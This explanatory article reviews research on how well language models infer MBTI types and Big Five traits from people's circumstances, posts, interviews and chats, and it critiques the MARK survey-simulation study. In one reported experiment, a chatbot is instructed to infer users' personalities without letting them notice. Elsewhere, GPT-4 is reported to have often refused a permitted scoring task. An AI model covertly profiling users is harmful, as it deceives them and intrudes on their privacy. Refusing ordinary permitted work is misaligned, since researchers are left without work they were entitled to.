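# How Well Language Models Infer Personality Types from Text, and Why Broad Groups Are Predicted Better than Single Types

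## Personality types, roles and traits

In *Beyond Demographics*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) had two language models guess the personalities of American survey respondents from facts such as age, job and religion. Both models put about 70% of respondents in the right one of four broad groups. Of the sixteen narrower types that make up those groups, one model chose the right type for 15% of respondents and the other for 31%.

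Both the groups and the types belong to the tradition of the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI), a questionnaire. Katharine Cook Briggs and her daughter Isabel Briggs Myers, neither of them a psychologist, developed it in the 1940s to make the Swiss psychiatrist Carl Jung's 1921 theory of psychological types usable by ordinary people. Jung had discussed three of the test's four distinctions, and Briggs and Myers worked out the fourth. The Myers-Briggs Company, which sells the test today, compares a personality preference to handedness. Most people can write with either hand if they must, but find one easier.

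The test covers four such preferences and gives a letter for each:

- **E or I (extraversion or introversion):** whether people get their energy from the outside world of people and things or from their own thoughts and reflections.
- **S or N (sensing or intuition):** whether they trust concrete information from the senses or prefer connections and possibilities. Intuition takes the N because introversion already has the I.
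- **T or F (thinking or feeling):** whether they decide by objective logic or by the effect on people and the fit with their own values.
- **J or P (judging or perceiving):** whether they like an ordered life with matters settled or a spontaneous one with options open.

A type combines one letter from each of four pairs, which makes 16 types. ISFJ, for instance, stands for introversion, sensing, feeling and judging. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which Liu and colleagues also used, assigned this type to a 44-year-old married Catholic homemaker with two children in urban Georgia.

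### From sixteen types to four roles

Sixteen categories are hard to keep in mind, and popular accounts of the MBTI often group them into four. The website 16Personalities, which offers a free MBTI-style test, calls these groups roles. The table takes its groups from 16Personalities' *Roles Defined*, with the usual MBTI letters (the site calls S "Observant" and P "Prospecting"). The last column shows which letters don't affect the role.

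| Role | Letters that fix it | Types | Letters that drop out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts | N and T | INTJ, INTP, ENTJ, ENTP | E/I and J/P |
| Diplomats | N and F | INFJ, INFP, ENFJ, ENFP | E/I and J/P |
| Sentinels | S and J | ISTJ, ISFJ, ESTJ, ESFJ | E/I and T/F |
| Explorers | S and P | ISTP, ISFP, ESTP, ESFP | E/I and T/F |

A role keeps two of a personality type's four letters. One is always S or N. The other is T or F for N types and J or P for S types. No role includes E or I, so you can't tell from a person's role whether they are an introvert.

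ISFJ, for example, is a Sentinel type because it contains S and J. Changing the I to E or the F to T keeps it in the Sentinel role, but changing the J to P gives ISFP, an Explorer, and changing the S to N gives INFJ, a Diplomat. A model that guesses ESTJ for an ISFJ person therefore gets the role right with two letters wrong, while a guess of ISFP has only one letter wrong but misses the role.

The grouping goes back to David Keirsey, an American psychologist who came across the MBTI in 1956 and set out his own theory of temperament in *Please Understand Me* (1978) and later books. He sorted the sixteen types into Artisans (SP), Guardians (SJ), Idealists (NF) and Rationals (NT), the same four sets under other names. Keirsey focused on observable behaviour and treated S/N as the main divide, whereas Myers, following Jung, had treated E/I as the main one. Myers also grouped ESTJ with ENTJ,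 because in her theory both rely mainly on the same kind of thinking, while Keirsey made ESTJ a Guardian and ENTJ a Rational. The four roles are therefore only one possible way to group the sixteen types by their letters.

### The Big Five and continuous scores

Academic psychologists mostly prefer another scheme, the Big Five, which came more from statistics than from a theory of the mind. Researchers looked at which answers tend to go together across many people and repeatedly found five clusters, called domains. Openness covers imagination and curiosity, and conscientiousness covers self-control and orderliness. Extraversion is close to the everyday sense of the word. Agreeableness covers kindness and cooperation, and neuroticism is the tendency to be anxious, moody and easily stressed.

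Each domain contains narrower traits called facets. The longest common questionnaire has six for each domain, or thirty in all. Openness, for example, includes a taste for fantasy, an appreciation of art and a willingness to question tradition, and two people with the same openness score can differ on all of these. In *Assessing the Structure of the Five Factor Model of Personality*, Petri Kajonius and John Johnson tested this structure on a free 120-question version, using one of the largest public samples in the United States. The data clearly supported the five domains and also supported their facets, though openness was the least coherent domain.

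Both schemes have a broad level and a narrow one, but the MBTI assigns a category while the Big Five gives a continuous score. For *How accurate are popular personality test frameworks at predicting life outcomes?*, Ferretti, Greenberg and Nnaemeka (2024) wrote their own MBTI-style test. It scored people on each of the four scales, then converted each score to a letter by splitting the scale at the 50th percentile. People at the 51st and 95th percentiles for extraversion both become E, while someone at the 49th becomes I, although they are almost identical to the person at the 51st.

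The two schemes also overlap. In Ferretti and colleagues' data, E/I correlated with Big Five extraversion, S/N with openness (N types were more open) and T/F with agreeableness (F types were more agreeable). J/P was related to three Big Five domains. None of the four letters corresponds to neuroticism.

### How researchers score a guess

Researchers usually check a guess about someone's personality against a **self-report label**, the score or type from a questionnaire that the person filled in. For example, a forum user might take an online test and write "INFJ" in her profile, although she may have misremembered the result or taken a poor test. Liu and colleagues had no self-report labels for their respondents and instead used types that another language model had assigned.

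**Accuracy** is the share of a model's guesses that match the label. It depends heavily on what counts as a match. When Ferretti and colleagues compared the results of their own test with the types that 118 participants remembered from earlier tests, single letters agreed 72% of the time and the full type 32% of the time.

The **chance level** is the accuracy that guessing would reach. With sixteen equally common types, a guess is right 6.25% of the time, and with four equally common roles, 25% of the time. Real types are not equally common, which raises the chance level. *Explainable Multi-Label Classification of MBTI Types* (Kong and Sokolova, 2024) used 3,886 entries from an online personality forum, of which 881 belonged to the most common type. A program that always named that type would be right about 23% of the time.

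Accuracy suits categories, but for continuous scores researchers mostly use **correlation**, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, with 0 meaning no such relation. Suppose three people score 20, 30 and 40 out of 100 on extraversion and a model predicts 60, 70 and 80. The correlation is 1 because the predictions have the same order and spacing as the people's scores. But if the scale is split at 50, the model labels all three introverts as extraverts, so its letter accuracy is zero.

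**Reliability** is the consistency of a measurement. Bathroom scales are unreliable if they show a different weight each time the same person steps on them. Two common checks for a questionnaire are internal consistency, the degree to which answers to questions about the same trait agree, and test-retest reliability, the degree to which people get the same result when they take the test again. A reliable test can still lack validity, which means it doesn't measure what it is supposed to.

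### What psychologists think of the MBTI

The individual MBTI scales are fairly reliable. The Myers-Briggs Company reports internal consistency of around .90, where .70 is the usual minimum, and correlations of .81 to .86 between two sittings up to fifteen weeks apart. The company has an interest in these results, but *A 25-Year Review and Psychometric Synthesis of the Myers–Briggs Type Indicator* (Erford, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) pooled research from 193 studies and found similar internal consistency, .845 to .921. The review included no retest studies.

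Whole types are much less stable, since all four letters have to come out the same. By the company's own figures, only about half of people get the same type on a second sitting. That is eight times the chance level, but the label a model is meant to predict would still often have been different a few weeks later. *A critical analysis of MBTI-based personality profiling with large language models* cites an experiment in which 47% of participants kept their full type after five weeks, and argues that such figures limit what a model's accuracy can mean.

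The deeper objection is that people may not fall into distinct types. Ferretti and colleagues found that scores on each scale had a roughly bell-shaped distribution, with most people near the middle. If thinking and feeling people differed in kind, as left-handers and right-handers do and as the theory behind the test holds, scores should cluster towards the two ends. Robert McCrae and Paul Costa, who developed a leading Big Five questionnaire, had also found no support for distinct types in *Reinterpreting the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator from the perspective of the five-factor model* (1989), a study of 468 adults. But they found that the four MBTI scales measured aspects of four of the Big Five domains, so the letters do carry coarse information about personality.

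The coarseness of personality types makes predictions less accurate. Ferretti and colleagues gave 559 Americans a Big Five test and an MBTI-style test, then tried to predict 37 facts about their lives, such as how often they exercised and how many close friends they had. The Big Five did about twice as well as the four-letter types. Even so, its predictions correlated only .23 with the facts, so neither test reveals very much about any one person's life. The team reported in Scientific American (*Personality Tests Aren’t All the Same. Some Work Better Than Others*) that keeping the continuous scores would have improved the MBTI-style predictions by about 38%. The team could not use the official MBTI, which is proprietary, so the results apply to tests of this style and only indirectly to the MBTI itself.

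The four letters are probably not equally valid. A committee of the US National Academy of Sciences concluded in 1991 that only the E/I scale agreed well with comparable scales in other tests while staying distinct from unrelated ones, and that the evidence for S/N and T/F was weaker. This is a concern for the roles, which leave out E/I and are based first on S/N.

Few academic researchers in the field endorse the MBTI, and Clearer Thinking's *MBTI-Style Personality Tests* (2025) lists critical reviews going back to the 1990s. The MBTI's publisher rejects much of the criticism but agrees that employers should not use the test to choose staff.

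Researchers who work with language models still use the MBTI, largely for practical reasons. One is that people who enjoy the MBTI announce their type online and then write a great deal, so a researcher can collect thousands of labelled posts. Kong and Sokolova used posts from Reddit boards devoted to the individual types, as well as the forum collection, where each entry holds up to 50 posts by one person. People who post this way are an unrepresentative sample. In the forum collection, the four types beginning with IN made up more than two thirds of the entries, and the four beginning with ES about 2%.

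The other reason is that MBTI theory gives each type four mental functions in a fixed order of strength. For ISFJ the order is introverted sensing, extraverted feeling, introverted thinking and extraverted intuition. A researcher can instruct a model to reason through the functions one at a time, giving the first the most weight. The Big Five has no comparable sequence. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the MBTI is less reliable and less valid than the Big Five and say they chose it for "computational tractability". However, the ordered functions are among the weakest parts of the theory. The psychologist James Reynierse examined them in a series of studies and concluded that they do not fit the evidence and that users of the MBTI would do better without them.

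## How a language model judges personality from text

The two models in Liu and colleagues' study worked from profiles, short descriptions of a person's circumstances. Most researchers give a model the person's own writing or speech, which is richer material, and score its judgement on the Big Five.

In a typical study, researchers collect text from people who have also filled in a personality questionnaire. A program sends each person's text to the model with a written instruction, called the prompt. The model returns numbers, usually one per trait, and the researchers compare these with the questionnaire results. Most studies are "zero-shot", meaning that the model sees no examples of texts with their correct scores and has to rely on what it learned about language and personality in its general training.

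### What goes in

*A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes passive from conversational assessment. Passive assessment uses existing text or text that people produce without being questioned by the model. In conversational assessment, the model talks to the person.

Social media posts are the classic passive source. *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (Peters and Matz, 2023) used the latest 200 status updates from each of 1,000 Facebook users. Updates averaged 17 words, so the models had about 3,400 words per person.

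Language models can also judge personality from transcribed speech. *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) used interviews with 518 adults, including firefighters, people with multiple sclerosis and first-year college students. Each person answered three to five questions about the previous day, difficult events and how they had coped. The transcripts averaged 2,955 words and ranged from 387 to 7,143. *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries* (Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues, 2026) used one-minute videos that 108 people recorded every day for two or three weeks about the most significant event of that day. Each recording came to about 120 words, or roughly 1,800 words per person in total.

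In conversational studies, the amount of text depends partly on the model. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*, Peters, Cerf and Matz (2024) had 566 Americans each exchange 15 messages with a chatbot built on GPT-4. The participants knew they were talking to an AI but not what the study was about.

### Ways of asking for a score

The simplest method is to have the model rate the text directly. Peters and Matz told GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate the text on each of the five traits from 1 to 5 and return only the numbers. Those models could read only a limited amount at once, so a program sent the updates in batches of 20 and averaged the ratings.

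Many prompts also explain the traits. Marengo, Montag and Settanni (2025), in *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models*, listed adjectives for both ends of each trait, such as "talkative" and "reserved" for extraversion. Maharjan, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Psychometric Evaluation of Large Language Model Embeddings for Personality Trait Prediction*, listed facets instead, such as order and self-discipline under conscientiousness. Asking for more than a score does not always help. Piastra and Catellani (2025), in *On the emergent capabilities of ChatGPT 4 to estimate personality traits*, had GPT-4 state its confidence in each score, but the confidence figures were unreliable and made the scores worse.

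Another method has the model read someone's words and respond to each statement in the questionnaire as that person would. A program then adds up the answers with the questionnaire's normal scoring key. Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026) did this with seven commercial models in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*. The model and the person respond to the same statements, and a mistake on one may cancel out a mistake on another.

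A researcher can also have the model reason before it scores, which is called chain-of-thought prompting. In an earlier test on the same interviews, *Evaluating LLM Alignment on Personality Inference from Real-World Interview Data* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) had the model summarise the emotional tone and main themes, pick out statements linked to each trait, justify its scores, and then give them. A related method, PsyCoT, uses the questionnaire's statements as the reasoning steps.

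Any of these methods can include averaging. If two runs of a model agree at level *r*, the average of *k* runs has a reliability of *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). Marengo and colleagues sent every prompt ten times. For conscientiousness, single GPT-4o ratings of the same year's posts agreed at .70, so the formula predicts .96 for an average of ten, which matches what they found. Averaging repeated runs makes the ratings more consistent but doesn't make them correct. Averaging ratings from different models can also reduce errors, as long as the models don't all make the same ones.

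Unlike prompting, fine-tuning changes the model itself. Researchers continue its training on texts paired with the correct scores, then test it on people whose texts it has not seen. Zhu and colleagues trained a model on texts from about 414 of their participants and tested it on the other 104 or so. Fine-tuning requires labelled data, while zero-shot prompting does not, and a model tuned on one kind of text may do worse on another.

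### One text, scored two ways

Here is a made-up post:

> Finally sorted the garage. Every box has a label and the tools hang in order of size. Priya rang about drinks but I said I was shattered, which was half true. Soup, tomorrow's packed lunches, bed by ten.

With direct rating, a model might return openness 3, conscientiousness 5, extraversion 2, agreeableness 3 and neuroticism 2. To fill in a questionnaire, it would rate statements like the six invented ones below from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). Some statements describe the low end of a trait, so the scoring key subtracts those ratings from 6.

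| Trait | Statement | Model's answer | Score after reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | I keep things in their place | 5 | 5 |
| Conscientiousness | I leave jobs half finished | 1 | 5 |
| Conscientiousness | I make plans and stick to them | 4 | 4 |
| Extraversion | I feel at ease in a crowd | 3 | 3 |
| Extraversion | I go quiet around strangers | 3 | 3 |
| Extraversion | I look for company after a long day | 1 | 1 |

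The conscientiousness score is 14 ÷ 3, or 4.7, and the extraversion score is 7 ÷ 3, or 2.3. The two methods agree closely here, but the questionnaire makes it easier to see where evidence is missing. The post describes what the writer does after a long day but doesn't mention crowds or strangers, so the model defaults to the middle of the scale. The post also contains little evidence about openness, yet both methods would produce a score for it.

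If the writer's own questionnaire gives an extraversion score of 3.0, the model's 2.3 is off by 0.7. The **mean absolute error** is the average of these gaps over everyone in a study. Correlation, the more common measure, only makes sense across many people.

A model's scores can have a low average error without correlating with self-reports. In Zhu and colleagues' interviews, GPT-5 mini's openness scores were off by less than 0.7 points on average, the smallest error for any trait, but had no correlation with the self-reports (−.03). Most participants had similar openness scores, so any guess near the middle was close. For conscientiousness, the average error was more than 1.4 points. Giving every participant the group's mean of 2.74 would have reduced it to 1.3 at most, since the mean absolute error around the mean can't exceed the standard deviation.

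### How accurate the scores are

In Peters and Matz's Facebook study, now mostly of historical interest, the models' personality ratings correlated with people's self-ratings at an average of .27 for GPT-3.5 and .31 for GPT-4. Programs trained specifically to predict personality from Facebook posts had reached about .37, so the chatbots came fairly close without that training. The models also systematically rated people as less conscientious, less agreeable and more neurotic than the people rated themselves, an error that correlation does not measure.

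Marengo and colleagues repeated the exercise with newer models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on 1,214 Italian Facebook users and found weaker results. Even after averaging ten runs, two models and two years of posts, the correlations with the personality test ranged from .13 for neuroticism to .23 for extraversion. Part of the shortfall came from the test, which had only two questions per trait. An unreliable test lowers these correlations, and dividing by the square root of its reliability gives an estimate of what they would be without that noise. For openness the reliability was .42, so .20 becomes .20 ÷ √.42 = .31. After the correction, the correlations ranged from .18 to .31. The team also removed any effect of age and sex, so the correlations don't include accuracy that came from guessing either.

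Results were better when people talked freely. Wright and colleagues used two samples, in which people either said whatever came to mind or kept daily video diaries. The seven models differed in accuracy, and their averaged ratings agreed best with the self-reports. Wright and colleagues judged this agreement equal to or better than established benchmarks, including the usual agreement between a person's self-rating and other people's ratings of them. *Stories of Your Life as Others* (Wigler, Tsfasman and Matej Hrkalovic, 2026) gives the correlation for the streams of thought as .415. Ringwald and colleagues, from the same research group as Wright, found a similar average of .42 when six models scored daily diaries for psychological problems such as negative mood and withdrawal, which are not Big Five traits.

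Peters, Cerf and Matz varied how much a chatbot encouraged users to talk about themselves. All three versions ran on the same model and allowed the same number of messages. The first was instructed to get to know the user and work out their Big Five traits without letting them notice. It reached an average correlation of .443, with individual traits between .245 and .640. The second, which only tried to get to know the user, reached .218, and the third, which acted as an ordinary helpful assistant, reached .117. Users found the first version as natural and pleasant as the second.

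In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026), Matšenas, Lello and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash hold 20 short chats with each participant, four per trait, starting from questions such as what they had needed to get done that week and how it had gone. A separate model then read all the transcripts and scored the traits. Its scores' correlations with those from a 50-question test ranged from .38 for agreeableness to .58 for extraversion. With only 33 participants, the true correlation behind the .38 could plausibly be anywhere from about .04 to .64. Participants rated the chat-based and questionnaire profiles as equally accurate even though the two gave significantly different scores for agreeableness and extraversion, so people's sense that a profile fits them is a weak test of its accuracy.

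Zhu and colleagues' interviews gave the most discouraging zero-shot result. GPT-5 mini's best correlation was .158, for conscientiousness, and its correlations for openness, extraversion and neuroticism were at or slightly below zero. GPT-4.1 mini had done little better in the team's earlier experiment, with a best result of .25. The participants' personality test had only ten questions, but noise in the test can't explain these numbers, because correcting a correlation of zero for noise still gives zero.

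Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2025), in *Mind Reading or Misreading?*, tested models on a cruder task, labeling each trait only as present or absent. They ran GPT-4 and four small open models on student essays, Facebook updates and Reddit posts, using a short prompt and a longer one with trait descriptions. No combination was consistently reliable. The longer prompt produced fewer unusable answers but made the models more likely to label every trait as present. GPT-4 often refused to answer because of its safety training.

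Fine-tuning on the interviews improved GPT-4.1 mini's predictions for some traits, with correlations reaching about .70 for conscientiousness, .63 for agreeableness and .41 for neuroticism. The correlation for openness stayed below zero, and the one for extraversion was .39 in one training run and .17 in an identical second run. In a large sample of written answers, Chawota, Speer and colleagues (2026) also found that fine-tuned models agreed best with self-reports and zero-shot models worst (*Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*).

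The interview figures for conscientiousness and agreeableness are unusually high, though. Wigler and colleagues list earlier fine-tuned models that reached .37, about .40 and .53 on people's own words. Zhu and colleagues' test group had only about 100 people, and their sample combined five earlier studies that had asked different questions. A model could tell from a transcript about fighting fires which study it came from. If average scores differed between the studies, a fine-tuned model could have gained some of its accuracy by recognising the study instead of judging the individual.

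Wigler and colleagues used the newest models in these studies, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and got by far the highest figures, but on text that no human had written. They started with 290 real people's answers to the HEXACO, a questionnaire that measures five traits roughly like the Big Five and a sixth for honesty and humility. One model turned each person's answers into a detailed description, a second used the description to write that person's life story, and a third scored the story without seeing the description. The scores correlated .75 on average with the original answers. When the scoring model read the description itself, the correlation rose to .88, about as high as when people take the test twice.

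Wigler and colleagues point out that these figures are not comparable with the others, because the personality information was put into the text on purpose. But the figures do suggest that a model can recover traits very well from a text that expresses them clearly, at least in the way that another model would express them. People's own posts and interviews seem to contain much less of this information, or to express it in ways that models don't recognise.

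| Study | Text | People | Models and method | Correlation with self-report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters and Matz | Facebook posts | 1,000 | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, direct rating | .27 and .31 on average |
| Marengo and colleagues | Facebook posts | 1,214 | GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, direct rating, averaged | .13 to .23 |
| Wright and colleagues | Streams of thought | part of a total of over 160 | Several models answering as the person, averaged | .415 |
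| Peters and colleagues | Chats | 566, split between three chatbot styles | GPT-4, direct rating | .443, .218 and .117 on average |
| Matšenas and colleagues | 20 guided chats each | 33 | Gemini 2.5 Flash chats, scored by a model | .38 to .58 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Interviews | 518 | GPT-5 mini, direct rating | −.09 to .16 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Interviews | about 104 in the test group | GPT-4.1 mini, fine-tuned | −.14 to .72 |

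### Why the studies disagree

The kind of text probably matters most. Peters and colleagues held the model and the number of messages constant, and the average correlation still rose almost fourfold when the chatbot asked revealing questions. Chawota and colleagues similarly found that writing prompts designed to bring out a particular trait did better than generic ones, because the written answers contained more material relevant to the trait. Ringwald and colleagues' diary question also invites such material, since it asks how the person behaved and felt. Zhu and colleagues suggest that their structured interviews may partly explain why their zero-shot results fell far below Wright and colleagues'.

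However, *The Effect of Prompt Construct Relevance* (Li, 2026) had models score personality from chats in which 133 people discussed their job interests. The scores were about as valid as those from chats designed to assess personality. Talking about the work one enjoys may reveal a lot about personality, and a modest difference between the two kinds of chat would be hard to detect with 133 people.

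Accuracy depends less on the amount of text than one might expect. Peters and Matz's models did better with more posts, but for most traits they were close to their best long before the full 200. Across studies, models did far better with the daily diaries, at about 1,800 words per person, than with the interviews, at almost 3,000. Very short texts are an exception. Half of the Reddit posts that Di Cursi and colleagues used had 25 words or fewer, and the models had to judge each post separately.

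Changing the prompt has had mixed effects. Asking the model to reason first made almost no difference on the interviews, where GPT-5 mini's best correlation was .158 without reasoning and .155 with it. PsyCoT did improve GPT-3.5's results, but in tests that used categories rather than continuous scores. Wright and colleagues got good results by having models answer as the person, while Zhu and colleagues got poor results by having models rate the person directly. The two teams also used different texts, models and questionnaires, so we can't tell from their results which method is better.

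Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. If the model's scores and the self-reports jointly follow a normal distribution, and researchers split both at the median into high and low, the share of people with matching labels is ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π, where *r* is the correlation.

| Correlation | People with matching high/low labels |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| .12 | 54% |
| .29 | 59% |
| .44 | 65% |
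| .75 | 77% |

Di Cursi and colleagues take 60% as the typical accuracy of older programs on high/low labels, which corresponds to a correlation of about .31. Peters and Matz report a correlation of .29, which is about the same level of skill, but they present it as evidence that models can infer personality, while Di Cursi and colleagues conclude that models are not yet suitable for the task. Uneven labels also distort accuracy by raising the chance level, which was 82% for conscientiousness on the Reddit posts because only 2,512 of the 14,221 posts had the "high" label.

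The choice of model seems to matter less, among the models in these studies. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by .04 on Facebook posts, but the difference was not statistically significant for any trait. GPT-5 mini did no better than the older GPT-4.1 mini on the interviews, though both are small versions and larger ones might have done better. In Wigler and colleagues' study, nine pairings of a story-writing model with a scoring model all gave results between .72 and .75.

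Models also make similar mistakes, which limits how much averaging can help. Marengo and colleagues' two models, each averaged over runs and years, correlated .83 with each other on extraversion but only .21 and .22 with the self-reports. If each of *m* models correlates *r* with the self-report and *ρ* with every other model, their average correlates *r* / √((1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*) / *m*) with the self-report. For these two models the formula gives about .22, close to the observed .23. Adding more models of the same kind could not raise the correlation above .24.

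Averaging the judgements of several models helps more when the models disagree more. Agreement between models is poor evidence that they are right, which is a problem for any study that treats one model's judgements as the correct answers when scoring another.

No trait is reliably the easiest to judge. Extraversion and openness had the best results on the Italian Facebook posts, while fine-tuning on the interviews worked for conscientiousness and agreeableness but failed for openness. Di Cursi and colleagues found openness and agreeableness easier than extraversion and neuroticism. The inconsistent results for openness matter most for the four roles, because openness is linked to S/N.

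### Compared with people who know the person

Friends and partners don't fully agree with a person's self-report either, so a fair test of a model is whether it agrees as closely as they do. For 68 of the Facebook users, Peters and Matz also had ratings from a friend, based on a ten-question test. The friends' ratings correlated .30 on average with the self-reports, about the same as GPT-4's ratings did across the full sample. With so few people, the true correlation for friends could easily be .1 or .5.

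GPT-4's scores correlated .28 with the friends' ratings, so GPT-4 and the friends probably used some of the same signals. On conscientiousness, the model and the friends agreed with each other more than either agreed with the person's self-report, perhaps because people see their own conscientiousness differently from how others do. If so, a model that disagrees with a self-report is not always wrong about the person.

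*Can ChatGPT read who you are?* (Derner, Kučera and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-4's personality judgements with those of humans. The 155 Czech participants each wrote four short texts, including a cover letter and a letter of apology. Their partners filled in a personality questionnaire about them, and two outside raters also judged their traits. Both the partners and the raters matched the participants' self-reports better than GPT-4 did. GPT-4 tended to rate people "high" on a trait and rarely used "low". Di Cursi and colleagues describe the same tendency in GPT-3, which often gave people socially desirable traits.

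Wright and colleagues make a stronger claim, but it rests on an indirect comparison. They compared their models' agreement with self-reports to the agreement typical between people and those who know them. The University of Michigan's article announcing the study, *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell*, opens by suggesting that AI may understand people better than their close family and friends do, but later acknowledges that the study did not test the models against friends or family. The models' scores did predict the participants' daily behaviour and mental health outcomes, which is useful evidence because it doesn't depend only on how people see themselves.

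## The study that compared roles with types

Unlike the models in the studies described so far, the models that scored 70% on roles and 15% and 31% on types could not read anything that people had written or said. Liu and colleagues wanted to simulate a survey and needed personality types only as an intermediate step. Their program, MARK (Multi-stAge Reasoning frameworK), gives a language model the profile of a real survey respondent and has it guess the person's type. The model then answers the survey's questions as someone of that type would.

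The respondents took part in the World Values Survey, which repeats standard questions about subjects such as religion, politics and trust in many countries. *Beyond Static Snapshots* (Pi, Miao and colleagues, 2026), which used the survey to follow how the values of social groups change, dates three of the survey's American rounds to 2006, 2011 and 2017. MARK guesses a person's type using only the facts the survey recorded about their circumstances.

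### From a profile to a type

The 44-year-old homemaker from Georgia is the paper's worked example. Her profile covers her marriage, children, religion and location, and also records that she finished high school, is an American citizen, and had spent savings and borrowed money.

MARK first has the model score each fact from 0 to 100 for how much stress it is likely to cause and give a short reason. GPT-4o gave 70 to the spent savings and borrowing, 40 to the lack of a paid job and 25 to the woman's age. Her overall stress score was 46.5.

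A second prompt has the model keep the facts that score above the person's average or seem likely to affect her personality or answers, and condense the rest into a paragraph. The homemaker's paragraph mentions a small household, the stability of marriage and the support of a religious community. It also calls her economic situation stable but limited, although GPT-4o had justified the score of 70 by citing severe pressure on her resources.

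The model then chooses mental functions, of which MBTI theory has eight: sensing, intuition, thinking and feeling, each in an extraverted and an introverted form. The paper describes introverted sensing as comparing the present with past experience and trusting what is already known, and extraverted feeling as seeking harmony with other people. Given all eight descriptions, the profile and the stress level, the model picks the person's strongest, or dominant, function. For the homemaker, GPT-4o picked introverted sensing.

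The next step was to choose the auxiliary function, the second strongest. In type theory, if the dominant function is a way of taking in information (sensing or intuition), the auxiliary must be a way of deciding (thinking or feeling), and vice versa. One function must also be introverted and the other extraverted. With introverted sensing as the dominant function, the only candidates were extraverted thinking and extraverted feeling, and GPT-4o picked extraverted feeling.

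An ordinary search program then fills in the two weakest functions, which are the opposites of the two already chosen, and looks up the type without further judgement. *Structured Personality Control and Adaptation for LLM Agents* (2026), which uses the same functions to give AI agents a personality, matches introverted sensing and extraverted feeling to ISFJ. Replacing extraverted feeling with extraverted thinking would give ISTJ.

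Each of the eight dominant functions can pair with two auxiliaries, which gives sixteen types. The table shows which types remain possible after the model's first choice, along with the four roles described earlier.

| Dominant function | Types still possible | Roles still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Introverted sensing | ISTJ, ISFJ | Sentinels |
| Extraverted sensing | ESTP, ESFP | Explorers |
| Introverted intuition | INTJ, INFJ | Analysts, Diplomats |
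| Extraverted intuition | ENTP, ENFP | Analysts, Diplomats |
| Introverted thinking | INTP, ISTP | Analysts, Explorers |
| Extraverted thinking | ENTJ, ESTJ | Analysts, Sentinels |
| Introverted feeling | INFP, ISFP | Diplomats, Explorers |
| Extraverted feeling | ENFJ, ESFJ | Diplomats, Sentinels |

So when the model picks a form of sensing as the dominant function, the role is already fixed, and the auxiliary function only decides between T and F. For the other six functions, the role depends on both choices. The model never chooses a role or any of the four letters directly. The homemaker's profile, for example, doesn't show how sociable she is. She is an ISFJ rather than an ESFJ only because GPT-4o ranked introverted sensing above extraverted feeling.

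GPT-4o gave a short reason for each function, citing a "strong preference for proven, secure approaches" for introverted sensing and concern for the welfare of family and community for extraverted feeling. Both reasons describe what someone might expect of a married Catholic homemaker, rather than anything the woman said or did. The spending and borrowing, if they indicate anything, hardly suggest a preference for security.

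Liu and colleagues acknowledge in an online summary that inferring personality from demographic facts can introduce bias. They respond that MARK treats these facts as signs of the pressures a person lives under, which may shape personality over time, instead of linking demographics directly to opinions. That may make the reasoning less crude, but it adds no information about the individual. The model receives the same input for two people with identical profiles, so any difference in the types it gives them comes from randomness in its output. The team allowed considerable randomness by setting the temperature, which controls how much a model's output varies, to 0.9.

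Once the type is set, the model drafts an answer to the survey question for each of the four functions and gives each answer a weight. When asked how important family was to the homemaker, GPT-4o answered "very important" for introverted sensing (weight 0.6) and extraverted feeling (0.5), "not very important" for introverted thinking (0.3) and "not at all important" for extraverted intuition (0.2). A final prompt combined these answers into "very important". The team later found that swapping in other personality types barely changed the simulated answers, and it reported personality accuracy in an appendix.

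### Where the right answers came from

A third model, Google's Gemini-2-pro, made the labels that stood in for the missing personality tests.

Gemini worked from the survey answers, which the guessing models did not see. The team gave it a survey question with the possible answers and asked how likely each personality type was, from 0% to 100%, to choose each one. The team collected the same estimates for roles. It then looked up the answers a respondent had given and chose the most probable role, then the most probable type within that role.

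Here is an invented example with a single question. Suppose a respondent called family very important, and Gemini had estimated these probabilities for that answer:

| Role | Probability for the role | Most probable type in the role | Probability for the type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinels | 90% | ESFJ | 94% |
| Diplomats | 87% | ENFJ | 95% |
| Explorers | 75% | ESFP | 83% |
| Analysts | 70% | ENTJ | 76% |

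Sentinel is the most probable role, so the respondent's label is ESFJ, even though ENFJ is the most probable single type. A change of a few points in Gemini's estimates would have made her a Diplomat. A respondent's many answers should give a steadier result than a single answer, but the appendix doesn't explain how the team combined the estimates from different questions.

The procedure also has a logical gap. Gemini estimated how likely people of each type are to give an answer, but a label should depend on how likely someone who gave that answer is to be of each type. These probabilities can be very different if some types are more common than others. Suppose 95% of a rare type call family very important, as do 90% of a type ten times as common. Someone who gives this answer is more than nine times as likely to belong to the common type, but the procedure picks the rare one. The appendix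 mentions no correction for this.

The 70%, 15% and 31% therefore measure how often two model procedures agreed, one guessing a type from a person's circumstances and the other from the same person's opinions. Neither had access to a personality test, so the figures could understate or overstate real accuracy. A model that judged everyone correctly would still lose points wherever Gemini's label was wrong. But the models may also share stereotypes, which would raise the figures. For example, a Catholic respondent is likely to say that religion matters to her. If both models associate religion with Sentinel types, one will assign her that role from her profile and the other from her answer, whatever her personality. In the Facebook study by Marengo and colleagues, two models agreed closely with each other about extraversion but only weakly with people's self-reports.

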